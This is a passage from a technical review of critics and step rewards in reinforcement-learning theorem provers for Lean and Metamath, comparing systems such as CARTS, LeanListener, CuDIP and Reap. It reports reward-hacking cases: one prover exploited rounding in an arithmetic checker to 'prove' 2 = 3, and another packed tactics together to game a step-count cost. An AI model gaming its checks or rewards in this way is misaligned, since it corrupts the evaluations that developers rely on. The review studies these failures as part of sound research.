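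The search also proved more theorems when it gave more weight to the policy's probabilities and to rarely visited states, relative to the critic's score. This agrees with the LeanProgress experiment, in which the critic's predictions helped when they made up a fifth of the ranking score but did badly when they made up all of it.

*CARTS* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) traces the weakness of critics to their training data. Many systems sample tactics from the policy and label every tactic that differs from the one in the finished proof as a failure. Some of these tactics are correct, so the labels include false negatives. Tactics labeled as failures also far outnumber those labeled as correct, so a critic can reach a low training error by rejecting nearly everything. In addition, researchers train critics mostly on library theorems but test them on competition problems.

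CARTS addresses each fault. Its critic learns from pairs of a tactic from a finished proof and an alternative, much like the sibling pairs of InternLM2.5-StepProver. This balances the labels and reduces the damage from alternatives that also work, because the critic only has to prefer the tactic from the proof. The system drops an alternative if the state it produces is too similar to the correct one, as measured by a text-embedding model. To adapt to new kinds of problems, it averages the critic's score with the share of the policy's tactics that Lean accepts at that point. If Lean rejects most of them, the policy probably handles that kind of problem poorly, and the score should be lower.

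Yang and colleagues measured how the pairs affected accuracy, using three small language models trained on Mathlib data. Guessing would be right half the time in all these tests.

| Training | Accuracy on new Mathlib data | Accuracy on other Lean projects |
|---|---|---|
| Each tactic labelled right or wrong | 63.0–67.4% | 50.7–52.2% |
| Pairs of tactics | 76.5–77.7% | 54.6–56.0% |

The two rows measure slightly different things. The critics in the first row had to classify each tactic separately, while those in the second only had to pick the better of two, which is easier. The first row's critics were also trained on five wrong tactics for every right one, so they would tend to reject too many in a balanced test, and they may rank tactics better than their accuracy suggests. The drop between the two columns doesn't depend on this difference, since both kinds of critic were close to chance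 outside the library they were trained on.

Yang and colleagues added data from those other projects to the training set for the critic that CARTS uses in its search. The critic then ranked 94.1% of 2,000 held-out pairs correctly, but the searches on MiniF2F's test problems improved very little.

| Search | ReProver | InternLM2-Math-Plus-1.8B | StepProver (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-first, no critic | 35.7% | 38.9% | 48.8% |
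| Monte Carlo tree search, no learned critic | 36.5% | 39.3% | 46.7% |
| The same with the corrected critic | 36.9% | 40.6% | 46.3% |
| CARTS without the corrected critic | 36.1% | 41.0% | 49.2% |
| Full CARTS | 37.7% | 41.0% | 49.6% |

With the critic added, Monte Carlo tree search solved one more problem with the first policy, three more with the second and one fewer with the third. The other component of CARTS makes the search try more varied tactics. When the search already had that component, adding the critic led it to solve four more problems with the first policy, the same number with the second and one more with the third. Each figure comes from a single search per problem, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

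None of these searches uses an uncorrected critic, so the experiment shows that the corrected critic adds little, but not whether correcting the training data helped the search. HyperTree Proof Search gives more direct evidence about false negatives because its hard and soft critics differ in how they label unfinished goals.

Using the share of accepted tactics changed the number of problems solved by one in either direction. It is a harmless rule of thumb in a search. As a step reward, it would have the same flaw as a penalty for errors, because a policy could raise it by using tactics that can't fail.

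### Wrong scores in searches that succeed

A search succeeds if it finds one proof, however many bad states it expands, so a count of proved theorems doesn't measure these detours. With DT-Solver's most accurate critic, 54.5% of the expansions in successful searches went to states off the right path. Some of those states may also have been provable, so this isn't the rate at which the critic overrates dead ends.

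When the critic overrates a single dead end, the search often wastes only one expansion, as it did with `intros` in the n + 0 = n example. Even if a hundred related dead ends all score higher than the next state of the real proof, expanding them uses only a fifth of a 512-expansion budget, and the search can still find the proof. The same errors would do more harm in a reward, because the policy learns from the reward.

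Other search methods limit the damage in different ways. Lample and colleagues let the average result of earlier visits gradually outweigh the policy's initial estimate, and they remove states where every tactic has failed. *Compile to Compress* picks the next draft proof to revise at random, with a much higher probability for higher-scoring drafts but some probability for even the lowest-scoring one.

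Some designers overrate states on purpose. When LEVER searches for short proofs, Jain and colleagues multiply a language model's estimate of the remaining proof length by 0.2. This makes unexplored goals look five times easier than the original estimate suggests, which encourages the search to try new routes.

However, searches don't recover from every critic error. Li and colleagues warn that any bias in the critic harms best-first search, which has no other guidance. In *MPS-Prover*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2025) describe two such failures in a prover with a similar distance critic. Sometimes the critic repeatedly favours the same few tactics, and the search stops making progress. At other times it leads the search into an unprovable state, for example after a misapplied proof by contradiction, and the whole attempt fails. In both cases the critic overrated states in real searches,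 although Liang and colleagues do not report how often this happens.

MPS-Prover limits the critic's influence by keeping up to four new states at each step and letting the critic pick only one of them. Three fixed rules pick the others: the state reached by the tactic with the highest score on a hand-written list, the state with the fewest separate cases, and the state with the shortest text.

The last two rules reward the features that make some false goals look easy, and both would rank `exfalso` highly. Each rule fills only one place in four in this search, so a state that one rule overrates can't crowd out the rest. MPS-Prover solved 67.6% of MiniF2F's test problems at its smallest budget, and HunyuanProver solved 59.8% at a similar one. The two systems also differ in policy and training data, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the extra rules contributed.

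A search can't correct a mistaken low score if it has deleted the state. In *VERITAS* (Acharya, Liao and colleagues, 2026), the critic is a general-purpose language model without special training. It estimates the chance that a few more steps will complete a partial proof, and the search drops states with very low estimates. After five failed attempts at a theorem, the critic also predicts whether the search will fail, and if so, the theorem gets a smaller budget.

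Acharya and colleagues ran the system on MiniF2F's test problems with two models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. Without the critic, the search proved one more theorem with one model and five more with the other, but cost 41% and 26% more. The number of proved theorems varied by only two across three runs of the full system, so the difference of five is probably not noise. The critic saved money but lost a few proofs, and the errors that mattered in this experiment were scores that were too low. A step reward would be more sensitive to scores that are too high.

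The test most similar to using a critic as a reward doesn't let the prover backtrack. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues took 3,743 goals from CompCert for which the tactic predictor's suggestions contained a proof. At each step, the prover ran the suggestion that led to the state the critic scored highest, so a single overrated dead end would make the proof fail. It proved 97.6% of the goals this way, compared with 92.8% when it always ran the most probable tactic, so the critic reduced the failures from about 270 to about 90.

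This is good evidence that the critic can choose among a fixed predictor's suggestions, but the experiment does not test the critic on states that only a policy trained on its scores would reach.

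## Training experiments that reward individual tactics

Search experiments test a critic on states that a fixed policy proposes, so they can't show how a step reward changes the policy. That requires training on the reward. Few experiments with proof assistants do this, and most of them take the reward from Lean's own feedback instead of a learned critic. They are still informative because Lean's feedback is exact, so if a prover gets worse while its reward rises, errors in the reward can't be the reason.

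### A reward for closing goals

Rajaee and colleagues trained the Lean prover ReProver with the goal-count reward described earlier and called the result LeanListener. A tactic earns 1.95 for closing a goal, 1.39 for leaving the number of goals unchanged, 0.95 for opening one, and 0 if it is invalid. The reward for valid tactics uses the softplus function, which is always positive, so even a tactic that opens three extra goals earns 0.40.

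These rewards depend mainly on validity. A harmless tactic earns 1.39 more than an invalid one, but closing a goal adds only another 0.56. The tactic that finishes the theorem earns the same 1.95 as any other that closes a goal. In the n + 0 = n example, `intros` would earn 1.39 and `induction n` would earn 0.95. Tactics that close goals after the induction earn their own rewards, but the induction step gets no credit for them because the training horizon is one tactic.

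For each state, the policy proposes eight tactics, and the system adds the human author's tactic if it is missing. Lean runs them all, and the training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each reward with the group:

credit = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The earlier example has one induction, three harmless tactics and four invalid ones, which is close to the untrained prover's average of 41% valid. The credits are about 0.5 for the induction, 1.1 for each harmless tactic and −1.0 for each invalid one, so training favours the harmless tactics more than twice as strongly as the induction. The induction's credit falls as the prover learns to write valid tactics, and it turns negative once harmless tactics replace two of the four invalid ones.

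The set-up also limits how far the policy can drift. All the training states come from human proofs, and the system reaches each next state by applying the human's tactic, not the policy's. The policy therefore starts every step from a provable state and can't get reward by opening and closing goals in a loop. A penalty for departing from the original model and a short run of 10,000 updates limit drift further.

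Training can still change which tactics the policy chooses. For example, `exfalso` leaves the number of goals unchanged, so it earns a reward of 1.39 in any state where it runs. The experiment can therefore show whether a policy learns valid but useless tactics, but it provides little evidence about whether the policy would learn to steer a long proof towards misleading states.

LeanListener became much better at writing valid tactics. The share of valid tactics among its top eight rose from 40.8% to 51.0%, and the share of states where it had no valid tactic fell from 12.7% to 7.4%. The share of test theorems it proved rose only from 52.76% to 53.21%. On a harder test set, whose proofs use premises that do not appear in the training proofs, it rose from 40.86% to 41.11%. In similar searches by George and colleagues, the result varied by about 0.6 points between runs, so it is not clear that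 proving improved. The gain in speed is more plausible, because the search wastes less time on tactics that Lean rejects. LeanListener needs up to 20% less time to prove the same number of theorems.

The two provers do not prove exactly the same theorems. LeanListener misses only one of the theorems that ReProver proves with a single tactic, but it misses more of those that take several. Rajaee and colleagues suggest that training with a longer look-ahead could improve this. One would expect this pattern from a reward that undervalues induction. But a retrained policy also has more chances to choose a different tactic in a longer proof, so any retraining would probably cause some of these losses. LeanListener must also have proved theorems that ReProver missed, since it did not prove fewer theorems overall.

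### More valid tactics, fewer proofs

Rajaee and colleagues also trained versions of the same prover on pairs of tactics, with direct preference optimization (DPO). Each pair contains a tactic y⁺ that Lean accepted and a tactic y⁻ that Lean rejected in the same state s. The loss is

−log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), where r(y) = β · log(π(y | s) / π₀(y | s))

Here π is the policy in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the original, and β is a constant. Training lowers the loss by increasing the accepted tactic's probability relative to the rejected one's. The loss doesn't depend on the number of goals, so the pairs train the policy only to prefer valid tactics.

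The accepted tactic in a pair could be a random one, the most probable of those that the policy had wrongly ranked below the rejected tactic, or the least probable of those. The pairs came either from the original model ("fixed") or from a copy updated every 50 training steps ("refreshed").

| Training | Valid among top 8 | States with no valid tactic | Average tactic length, in tokens | Theorems proved |
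|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ReProver) | 40.77% | 12.74% | 22.3 | 52.76% |
| Goal-count reward | 51.01% | 7.44% | 19.9 | 53.21% |
| Refreshed pairs, random | – | – | – | 50.25% |
| Refreshed pairs, most probable | – | – | – | 50.90% |
| Refreshed pairs, least probable | 44.75% | 11.88% | 27.4 | 50.85% |
| Fixed pairs, random | – | – | – | 35.99% |
| Fixed pairs, most probable | 37.75% | 29.10% | 111.2 | 33.18% |
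| Fixed pairs, least probable | 34.86–35.71% | 29.80–32.14% | 115.4–116.0 | 31.27% |

With refreshed pairs, the share of valid tactics rose by four points in the version for which the paper reports it, while the share of theorems proved fell by about two. In all three versions with refreshed pairs, the share of theorems proved fell by 1.9 to 2.5 points, more than run-to-run variation is likely to explain. Lean's verdicts were correct throughout, but the assumption that a prover with more valid tactics proves more theorems did not hold here.

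Rajaee and colleagues believe that length and validity were spuriously correlated in the training pairs, so the policy learned to write longer tactics that were not necessarily useful. The lengths in the table fit this explanation. But the untrained prover's valid tactics average 18.1 tokens, against 22.3 for all its tactics, so a policy that learned the true pattern would write shorter ones. The choice of pairs may have reversed the pattern. Two of the three methods use an accepted tactic only if the policy ranked it below the rejected one, and long tactics tend to rank low because every extra token lowers their probability. The human's tactic also ranks last when the policy didn't propose it. Random pairing doesn't favor low-ranked tactics, yet it did no better, so this can't be the whole explanation.

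The versions with fixed pairs did far worse, and their validity fell too. Every label in their 251,000 pairs was correct, but the labels covered only tactics that the original model had proposed. Training moved the policy to tactics five times as long, and the data contained nothing to correct this. A policy trained against a frozen critic could also move to tactics unlike those the critic was trained on. A learned critic would also make mistakes, unlike Lean.

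### Penalties up to the first error

The goal-count reward ignores whether the proof succeeds. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* ties the reward for each tactic to the outcome. Its models write whole proofs without seeing the tactic states in between. Lean then checks the text, splits it into tactics and reports where the errors are. Each tactic gets a score:

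- 1 if Lean accepts the whole proof
- −0.05 if the proof fails but the tactic comes before the first error
- −0.1 if the proof fails and the tactic contains the first error or comes after it

Once a proof breaks, later tactics count as errors even if Lean reports no error in them, because the model wrote them to continue a broken proof.

The model makes four attempts at each theorem, and training subtracts the group's success rate from every score. If one of the four attempts succeeds, each of its tactics gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. In the failed attempts, a tactic before the first error gets −0.30 and a tactic after it gets −0.35. This credit goes only to the first token of the tactic, usually its name, such as `apply` or `have`, while the ordinary outcome credit goes to every token of the proof.

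A failed proof therefore never earns positive credit, however many sound tactics it contains. A policy that fills its attempts with `symmetry` gains nothing unless it also finishes the proof. In a successful proof, useless tactics get the same 0.75 as the others, which could encourage padding, but the model's average output length stayed stable during training. When all four attempts fail, the outcome credit is zero and only the small penalties remain. These penalties make every attempted tactic less likely and are larger from the first error onward, so the model still learns something from theorems it can't yet prove.

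The experiment started from two 7-billion-parameter models and trained each on 10,000 theorems. The table gives the share of test problems solved within 32 or 64 attempts on MiniF2F and on ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate textbook exercises.

| Model | Benchmark | Attempts | Before training | Outcome only | Outcome and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean | MiniF2F | 32 | 55.9% | 55.7% | 57.1% |
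| STP-Lean | MiniF2F | 64 | 56.7% | 57.9% | 59.2% |
| STP-Lean | ProofNet | 32 | 17.2% | 17.4% | 18.6% |
| STP-Lean | ProofNet | 64 | 19.1% | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | MiniF2F | 32 | 54.9% | 55.3% | 56.3% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | MiniF2F | 64 | 57.2% | 57.4% | 57.8% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | ProofNet | 32 | 16.8% | 16.8% | 17.6% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | ProofNet | 64 | 17.7% | 17.6% | 18.5% |

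Adding the tactic scores improved on outcome-only training in seven of the eight comparisons and matched it in the other. The largest gain, 1.4 points on MiniF2F, amounts to between three and four problems, and many of the gains are no larger than the reported standard deviations. The consistency of the gains suggests a real but small benefit.

In another of the paper's experiments, every tactic in a failed proof gets −0.1, whether it comes before or after the error. The scores then contain no information about individual tactics and only repeat the proof's outcome on the first token of each tactic. STP-Lean still solved 57.7% and 58.7% of the MiniF2F problems this way, against 57.1% and 59.2% with separate penalties. On ProofNet, the separate penalties helped by about one point, or two problems. Much of the improvement on MiniF2F may therefore come from where the credit goes and how training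 scales it, rather than from Lean's feedback on individual steps.

Training on the tactic scores without the separate outcome credit was less successful. With 64 attempts, STP-Lean solved 56.8% of MiniF2F, about the same as before training, and 17.9% of ProofNet, slightly less than before. This version still rewards accepted proofs, since every tactic in one scores 1. The paper attributes the result to premature convergence without a global objective.

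The paper also prints a failed proof that shows how Lean's feedback can miss a poor plan. The problem, from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, is to find all functions f on the integers with f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)). The model wrote down the equation for nine pairs of small numbers, simplified the results and called `omega`, a tactic for linear integer arithmetic. `omega` failed because the goal concerns an unknown function at every integer. Only that call and the tactics after it get the larger penalty. The nine substitutions were already a poor plan, but they get the smaller penalty because Lean ran them without an error.

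A good progress critic would lower its score during those nine steps. The experiment doesn't include a learned reward model, because the training data such models usually need did not exist for Lean. Its limit on the step reward would also work with a learned critic. If a failed proof can never receive positive credit, a policy can't benefit from an overrated state unless it also finishes some proofs. But the critic then can't reward a promising attempt that fails, and rewarding such attempts is the main reason to have a critic.

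Other hand-written rewards have also had mixed results. Besides the goal-reduction reward that slightly lowered its score, *Leanabell-Prover-V2* tried a reward for using powerful automatic tactics and one based on the number of tactics. It solved 68.0% of MiniF2F's test problems with the first and 69.2% with the second, against 68.4% with rewards for success and failure alone. All these differences amount to three problems or fewer. As printed, the formula for the tactic-count reward gives longer proofs a higher reward, although the text describes short proofs as preferable.

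Wu and colleagues trained TacticZero with rewards for opening and solving goals, and it proved 132 of 268 test theorems without learning from any human proof. The follow-up experiments varied only the search strategy, so whether these rewards helped is unknown.

### Labels from search outcomes

Penalizing valid but useless tactics requires checking what happens after them. *OptProver* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) does this by searching. It adapts a step-level Lean prover to the mathematics of optimization, such as convexity and the convergence of algorithms, and takes its training pairs from search trees. In each pair, the preferred tactic lies on a finished proof, and the rejected one is an alternative from the same state that either caused an error or used up its search budget without a result. A harmless `symmetry`, which could be the preferred tactic in LeanListener's pairs, would usually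 be the rejected one here.

Their example of an attractive mistake is the inequality

Σ (uᵢ · log(uᵢ/vᵢ) − uᵢ + vᵢ) ≥ 0, for positive uᵢ and vᵢ

A library lemma splits the sum into two parts, the terms vᵢ and everything else. It is easy to prove that Σ vᵢ is non-negative, but the remaining part can be negative. For example, it equals −1 when there is a single term and u = v = 1. The split itself is harmless because it only rewrites the expression. The proof becomes impossible at the next step, when the prover tries to show that each part is non-negative by itself. Under LeanListener's reward, that step would earn 0.95 for opening a second goal, and proving Σ vᵢ ≥ 0 would then earn 1.95.

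Li, Nie and colleagues acknowledge that some rejected tactics might lead to a proof with unlimited search, but they accept this because they want the prover to prefer tactics that work within its budget. The finished prover solved over 55% of their 400 optimization problems. The pipeline also includes several rounds of expert iteration and a special weighting of the training data, so this score does not measure the effect of the pairs alone.

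They report another case in which valid tactics did not mean progress. Before using pairs, they trained the prover directly on formalized textbooks about real and convex analysis, and it then solved fewer problems. By their account, it had learned to write valid tactics in the textbooks' style, but these often failed to advance the proof and crowded out better ones in the search.

### Training on a learned critic's preferences

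Searching after every candidate tactic takes a lot of computation, and a critic that predicts the result would take much less. Shi, Zuo and colleagues (2025) trained a Lean prover with such a critic in *CuDIP*. This is the closest published experiment to the central question, but no published work appears to use a learned critic's score as a numerical reward after each tactic in a proof assistant. Ji and colleagues plan to do this with Leibniz, their model for judging proof steps. They note that squared error matters most for that use. Leibniz's squared error is slightly higher than that of the version with a conventional numerical output (0.334 against 0.312 for the logic mark), although Leibniz is better at ranking.

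CuDIP takes its states from existing proofs and sorts them by their distance from the end. Each round of training works on one distance, starting with the states closest to the end:

1. The current prover proposes several tactics for each state.
2. For a random subset of the states, the system runs each tactic and then makes several searches from the state it leads to. The tactic's score is the share of searches that find a proof.
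3. A language model, the score generator, learns to predict these scores and then scores the tactics for all the remaining states.
4. Two tactics for the same state form a pair if their scores differ by more than a threshold.
5. The prover trains on the pairs with DPO.

The score generator is a progress critic in the full sense, because it estimates the chance that the current prover will finish the proof. Its errors go directly into training. For example, if the goal is 0 ≤ a · b and both factors are at most zero, `apply mul_nonneg` leaves two unprovable goals, so a search would score it 0. If the score generator gives it 0.8 and the correct lemma 0.5, the pair trains the prover to prefer the mistake. The threshold does little to prevent this, because it removes pairs with similar scores and keeps those with a large difference, even when the scores are badly wrong.

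The trained prover solved 38.5% of the MiniF2F problems and 12.7% of the ProofNet problems, more than any baseline. The largest improvement was 7.4%, on MiniF2F's validation problems. These results are some evidence that training on a critic's judgement can work, because the prover should have got worse if overrated tactics had dominated the pairs. But the improvement also includes the effects of the pairs scored by real searches and of the gradual increase in difficulty. The success rates don't show how the prover would have done if searches had supplied all the scores.

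The method also gives the policy little opportunity to exploit the critic. The training states come from existing proofs, as in LeanListener, so the policy is never rewarded for steering a proof toward states that the critic scores incorrectly. The system fixes the pairs before each round of training, so the policy can't search for higher-scoring tactics during the round. In the next round, the score generator learns from new searches with the updated prover, which can correct errors the policy has learned. A reinforcement learner that collected the score after every tactic of its own attempts would lack these restrictions.

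CuDIP's training loop could include a test for exploitation with little extra work. At the start of each round, the updated prover proposes new tactics and the system searches after some of them. The previous round's score generator could rate those same tactics before it is retrained. Comparing its ratings with the search results would show whether training had moved the prover towards tactics that the score generator overrates. The rounds use states at different distances from the end of the proof, so a fair test would also need the same comparison for tactics from the prover before its update.

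## Systems that train prover and critic in a loop

CuDIP takes its training states from existing proofs, but most provers with a critic collect them from their own searches. Each round of training starts with proof searches on many theorems. The policy proposes tactics, and the critic's scores help determine which of the resulting states the search expands. The system then trains the next policy on tactics from these searches and the next critic on the search results. Both new models guide the next round, so one critic's mistakes affect the data used to train the next. Li and colleagues, for example, trained HunyuanProver's success critic on search trees that the previous round's critic had guided.

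### How errors carry over between rounds

As the prover improves, it reaches states unlike those in the critic's training data. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, trained a small Lean prover and its critic in a loop and logged the tactics the prover tried. Over the last 25 batches of searches, the median length of a tactic in a finished proof rose from 23 to 71 characters. The share of tactics that introduce an intermediate claim or restructure the goal, mostly `have`, rose from 9% to 31%. Each `have` adds a hypothesis the prover chose, so the critic had to score more and more states of a kind that was rare in earlier rounds. *Compile to Compress* describes a similar drift in whole-proof repair, where a prover that revises its own drafts starts to fail in new ways.

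Labels also depend on the prover that produced them. Li and colleagues define their success critic's target as the probability that the current policy will find a proof from a given state, so the correct score for the same state changes as the policy improves. In HyperTree Proof Search, the first proof found for cos(2x) = 1 − 2 sin(x)² had 130 steps, and the shortest found later had 27. A critic trained to predict the length of the first proof would soon have been predicting far too many steps.

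Old labels are more likely to be too pessimistic than too optimistic, because a better prover may prove goals that an earlier one could not, while existing proofs remain valid. Polu and colleagues replace the label on an unproved goal only when a later search proves it. Lample and colleagues store the critic's examples in a fixed-size queue, so new examples push out the oldest.

Some errors persist because the search avoids the states that would correct them. A common rule, which Lample and colleagues used for Metamath and Lean, picks the tactic with the highest value of

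Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average value the search has found after the tactic, P is the policy's probability for it, n is the number of visits to it, and N is the number of visits to all tactics at that state. The constant c sets the weight of exploration. Suppose two tactics both have P = 0.2, c is 1, and their values are 0.8 and 0.1. After one visit to the low-valued tactic, the search returns to it only after visiting the other about 50 times. If the budget runs out first, the search never revisits the low-valued tactic, even if its score was wrong.

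Wu and colleagues also use their critic to choose which theorems to keep searching. It scores every unproved theorem, and the search continues only on the half rated most provable. A provable theorem in the other half gets no more searches, so no new proof can correct its score. It can return to the search only if training on other theorems changes its score.

Overrated states are easier to correct because the prover visits high-scoring states more often. But these visits help the next critic only if the system uses them to give the overrated states low labels.

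### What trains the policy

In these systems, the policy learns by imitating tactics from accepted proofs:

policy loss = −Σ log π(a | s), summed over the states s and tactics a of those proofs

The critic selects training data, but its score does not serve as a reward or appear in this loss. Suppose a search runs `exfalso` and reaches an unprovable state that the critic scores at 0.99. The tactic is not part of any finished proof, so it produces no training example and the policy does not become more likely to use it. This prevents direct exploitation, in which the policy is rewarded for reaching a state that the critic overrates.

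The loop can run without a critic. *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search* (Xin, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes BFS-Prover-V2, which uses the same best-first search as its predecessor. Each round, it performs about ten million searches and then trains the policy on the successful proofs. The 7-billion-parameter version solved 82.4% of MiniF2F's test problems.

The systems with critics differ mainly in how they treat dead ends. The entry for AlphaProof is based on Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*.

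| System | Tactics that train the policy | Critic's label for a dead end |
|---|---|---|
| Polu and colleagues | Proofs found in any round, plus Mathlib proofs | Infinite length, if the search proved the theorem another way |
| HyperTree Proof Search, Lample and colleagues | A minimal proof from each successful search, plus the original training data | 0 if every tactic fails, otherwise the search's average |
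| *Aristotle* | Proofs found, without trivial ones | Negative example, if near a finished proof and either disproved or unproved after much effort |
| AlphaProof, Chen and Jiang | Proofs and disproofs found | None described |
| NanoProof, Kripner and Straka | Proofs found, after pruning, plus 10% human data | None |
| Reap, Wang and colleagues | Proofs found, later only the cheapest two per theorem | None |

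Polu and colleagues' loop discards failed searches because they contain only negative examples. As a result, the critic may not be corrected on the most harmful dead ends, the overrated states that use up a search's whole budget and make it fail. Such a state keeps its high score until a later search visits it and proves the theorem another way, or until training on other states changes the critic.

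Like LeanProgress, Reap and NanoProof train their critics only on states from finished proofs, so the training data contains no labelled dead ends. Within a single search, counting each tactic as one step partly corrects for this. If the critic scores every state in a dead end as two steps from completion, a state ten tactics past the entrance implies that the entrance is twelve steps from completion. The search raises its estimate for the entrance as it goes deeper, but this estimate doesn't become a training label, and the next search starts again from the critic's score.

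Imitation offers no protection when the check that accepts proofs is wrong. In an early version of Lample and colleagues' Equations environment, the program used approximate arithmetic to check statements without variables. By applying legal rules to both sides, the prover turned 2 = 3 into

e^(−e^(e^2)) = e^(−e^(e^3))

Both numbers are so small that the program rounded them to zero and accepted the equation. Tricks like this let the prover "prove" any statement, and its success rate reached 100%. Lample and colleagues then restricted the numerical check to exact arithmetic with rational numbers. A critic's error can't enter the training data this way, because a failed attempt doesn't count as a proof even if the critic gives it a high score.

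### Copying the search's preferences

Lample and colleagues also tried a method from the game-playing system AlphaZero that is closer to the direct route. The policy learned the tactics that the search preferred at all frequently visited goals, whether or not those goals had been proved. These preferences combine the policy's probabilities with values that come partly from the critic, so a high critic score could make a tactic more likely even if no proof followed.

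| Tactics used for training | Metamath, validation | Metamath, test | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search's preferences at all frequently visited goals | 51.6% | 54.4% | 37.5% |
| All proofs of the theorem | 57.4% | 54.8% | 37.5% |
| Minimal proofs of the theorem | 68.6% | 57.4% | 71.3% |
| All proofs of every solved goal | 61.2% | 57.2% | 40.6% |
| Minimal proofs of every solved goal | 65.0% | 58.8% | 78.1% |

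The Metamath figures allow eight attempts per theorem, and the Equations figures count identities proved at least once during training. Copying the search's preferences gave the worst result on Metamath and tied for the worst on Equations. On Metamath, the prover trained this way did worse than the model before the loop, which proved 61.0% of the validation theorems and 55.8% of the test theorems.

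This would be expected if the policy had learned to seek states that the critic overrates. But a model trained on all proofs of the theorem also did worse than the starting model on Metamath and equally badly on Equations, although every tactic in its training data belongs to a valid proof. Much of the damage therefore probably comes from learning unnecessary tactics. The results don't include how often the preferred tactics led to dead ends, so we can't tell how much the critic's errors added.

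A valid proof can contain many unnecessary tactics. Kripner and Straka's system removes a tactic if the proof still works without it, and in one representative run it shortened 59% of the proofs longer than one tactic. One proof of x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i) went from 30 tactics to three. Without this pruning, the policy would have learned to imitate the 27 unnecessary tactics as well.

### The indirect route

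The critic still affects which proofs the search finds and which it finds first. If it underrates states that follow an induction, for example, the search will find fewer proofs by induction, and the policy will train on fewer of them. The policy will then propose induction less often, which leaves even fewer successful examples for training the next critic. This process can narrow the range of tactics the policy proposes and favour proofs that score well under the critic's target. It can't directly teach the policy to enter dead ends, because every tactic the policy imitates belongs to a real proof.

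AlphaProof subtracts 1 from the return for each tactic on the longest branch only, and Chen and Jiang add that it does not discount later penalties. Because the other branches are not counted, the return can understate the number of tactics in a proof. In the proof of n + 0 = n, the induction takes one tactic, the base case one and the inductive step two. The return is −(1 + 2) = −3, although the proof has four tactics. An unnecessary `symmetry` in the base case would leave the return at −3, because the two branches would then be equally long. The value estimate is also ambiguous, since a large negative number can mean either a long proof or a dead end.

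Reap uses nearly the same cost, and its policy increasingly packed several operations into one tactic. In Lean, `t <;> u` runs u on every goal that t leaves. One of Reap's proofs ends with a single step that splits on whether a number is even or odd and calls the automatic tactic `grind` on both cases. Wang and colleagues compared three versions of the prover on MiniF2F's test problems. The proof lengths cover the 151 problems that all three solved, and the other rows cover all 244.

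| | Before the loop | After stage 4 | After stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved in 32 attempts | 62.3% | 78.3% | 79.9% |
| Average steps per proof | 21.7 | 11.2 | 5.2 |
| Tactics run in all searches | 24.6 million | 18.0 million | 6.0 million |
| Total time running tactics | 699 hours | 1,067 hours | 805 hours |

From stage 4 to stage 5, the number of tactics run fell by two thirds, but the time Lean spent on them fell by only a quarter. Compared with the prover before the loop, the final version ran a quarter as many tactics but used 15% more time. Some of the reduction came from simpler proofs. For example, when proving that the sum of the first n cubes equals the square of the sum of the first n integers, the later prover dropped many repeated rewrites and followed a clearer plan. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the policy also exploits constructs that lower the tactic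 count without reducing the computation.

Of these results, this one comes closest to exploitation by the indirect route, but it does not show the policy exploiting an error in the critic. The critic is trained to predict the counted cost, and it may have done so correctly. The fault is that a long compound tactic counts as one step. The critic's influence may also have been small, because switching it off in the final prover lengthened proofs by only about one tactic on average.

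From the fourteenth batch of stage 5, Wang and colleagues kept at most two proofs per theorem, those with the lowest estimated cost. This rule may have reinforced the trend toward longer tactics, but it didn't start it, because most of the growth came earlier. The median length of the tactics tried rose from 29 to 79 characters over the first ten batches and stayed near 94 after the rule began.

Other systems leave less room for packing several tactics into one. NanoProof limits a tactic to 24 tokens, while Reap allows 1,024. For Lean, Lample and colleagues choose the proof whose tactics take the least computing time, so combining slow tactics would gain nothing.

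### How often to retrain

Lample and colleagues normally sent new models to their searches every five minutes. For comparison, they tried delays of one hour and six hours in Equations, which made the loop more like ordinary expert iteration. They also ran Equations and Metamath with no updates. More frequent updates led to faster progress and a better final result. In Equations, the main run with updates reached 91.3%, compared with the starting model's limit of 36%. On Metamath's validation theorems, the fixed model levelled off at 66%, while the updated one passed 74% after seven days.

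Each update replaced the policy and the critic together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The curves also show the share of theorems proved at least once, which can't fall even if the prover gets worse. In the main run, the success rate with eight attempts rose from 55.8% to 65.6% on Metamath theorems whose statements the prover never saw in training. This is better evidence than the curves that the loop did not degrade the prover.

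Polu and colleagues retrained far less often, in eight rounds after the first model, and started each round from the same base model. A bias learned in one round could therefore reach the next only through the training data. They kept one copy of each proof step and each scored goal across all rounds, and labeled a goal that had several proofs with the length of the shortest. They found this deduplication important for stable training, but give no figures for a run without it. It may help because easy theorems get proved again in every round. Without deduplication, the same few tactics would take up a growing share of the data, and the policy would use them even more in the next round.

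With these precautions, the loop kept improving even though over 90% of the training data in the last round came from the prover's own searches. The success rate on held-out Mathlib theorems rose from 56.3% to 62.6%. In a separate run, Polu and colleagues added generated inequalities without proofs. The loop proved six inequalities at the highest difficulty level, whereas repeated searches without retraining proved none. These results show that a prover can keep improving for many rounds by imitating proofs from critic-guided searches, but they do not show that the critic stayed accurate.

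### One model for both jobs, and one problem at a time

Aristotle uses a single language model as both policy and critic. The prompts for the two tasks differ only in a marker that specifies whether to propose a tactic or estimate a value. Because the tasks share a model, an update meant for one can change the model's outputs on the other, and a misreading of the proof state, such as overlooking a hypothesis in the `mul_nonneg` example, can affect both.

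The prover and critic often share a model, but the weight given to the critic's training varies. Lample and colleagues weighted prover and critic training equally. Wang and colleagues reduced the critic's weight during training from 0.3 to 0.05 times the prover's.

Aristotle's critic learns from both successes and failures. The successes are states on finished proofs. The failures are nearby states that the search either disproved, by proving a goal's negation, or could not prove after significant effort. Unlike a failed search, a disproof gives a permanent label. The system also trains its policy on proofs of intermediate goals, treating each goal as a separate theorem.

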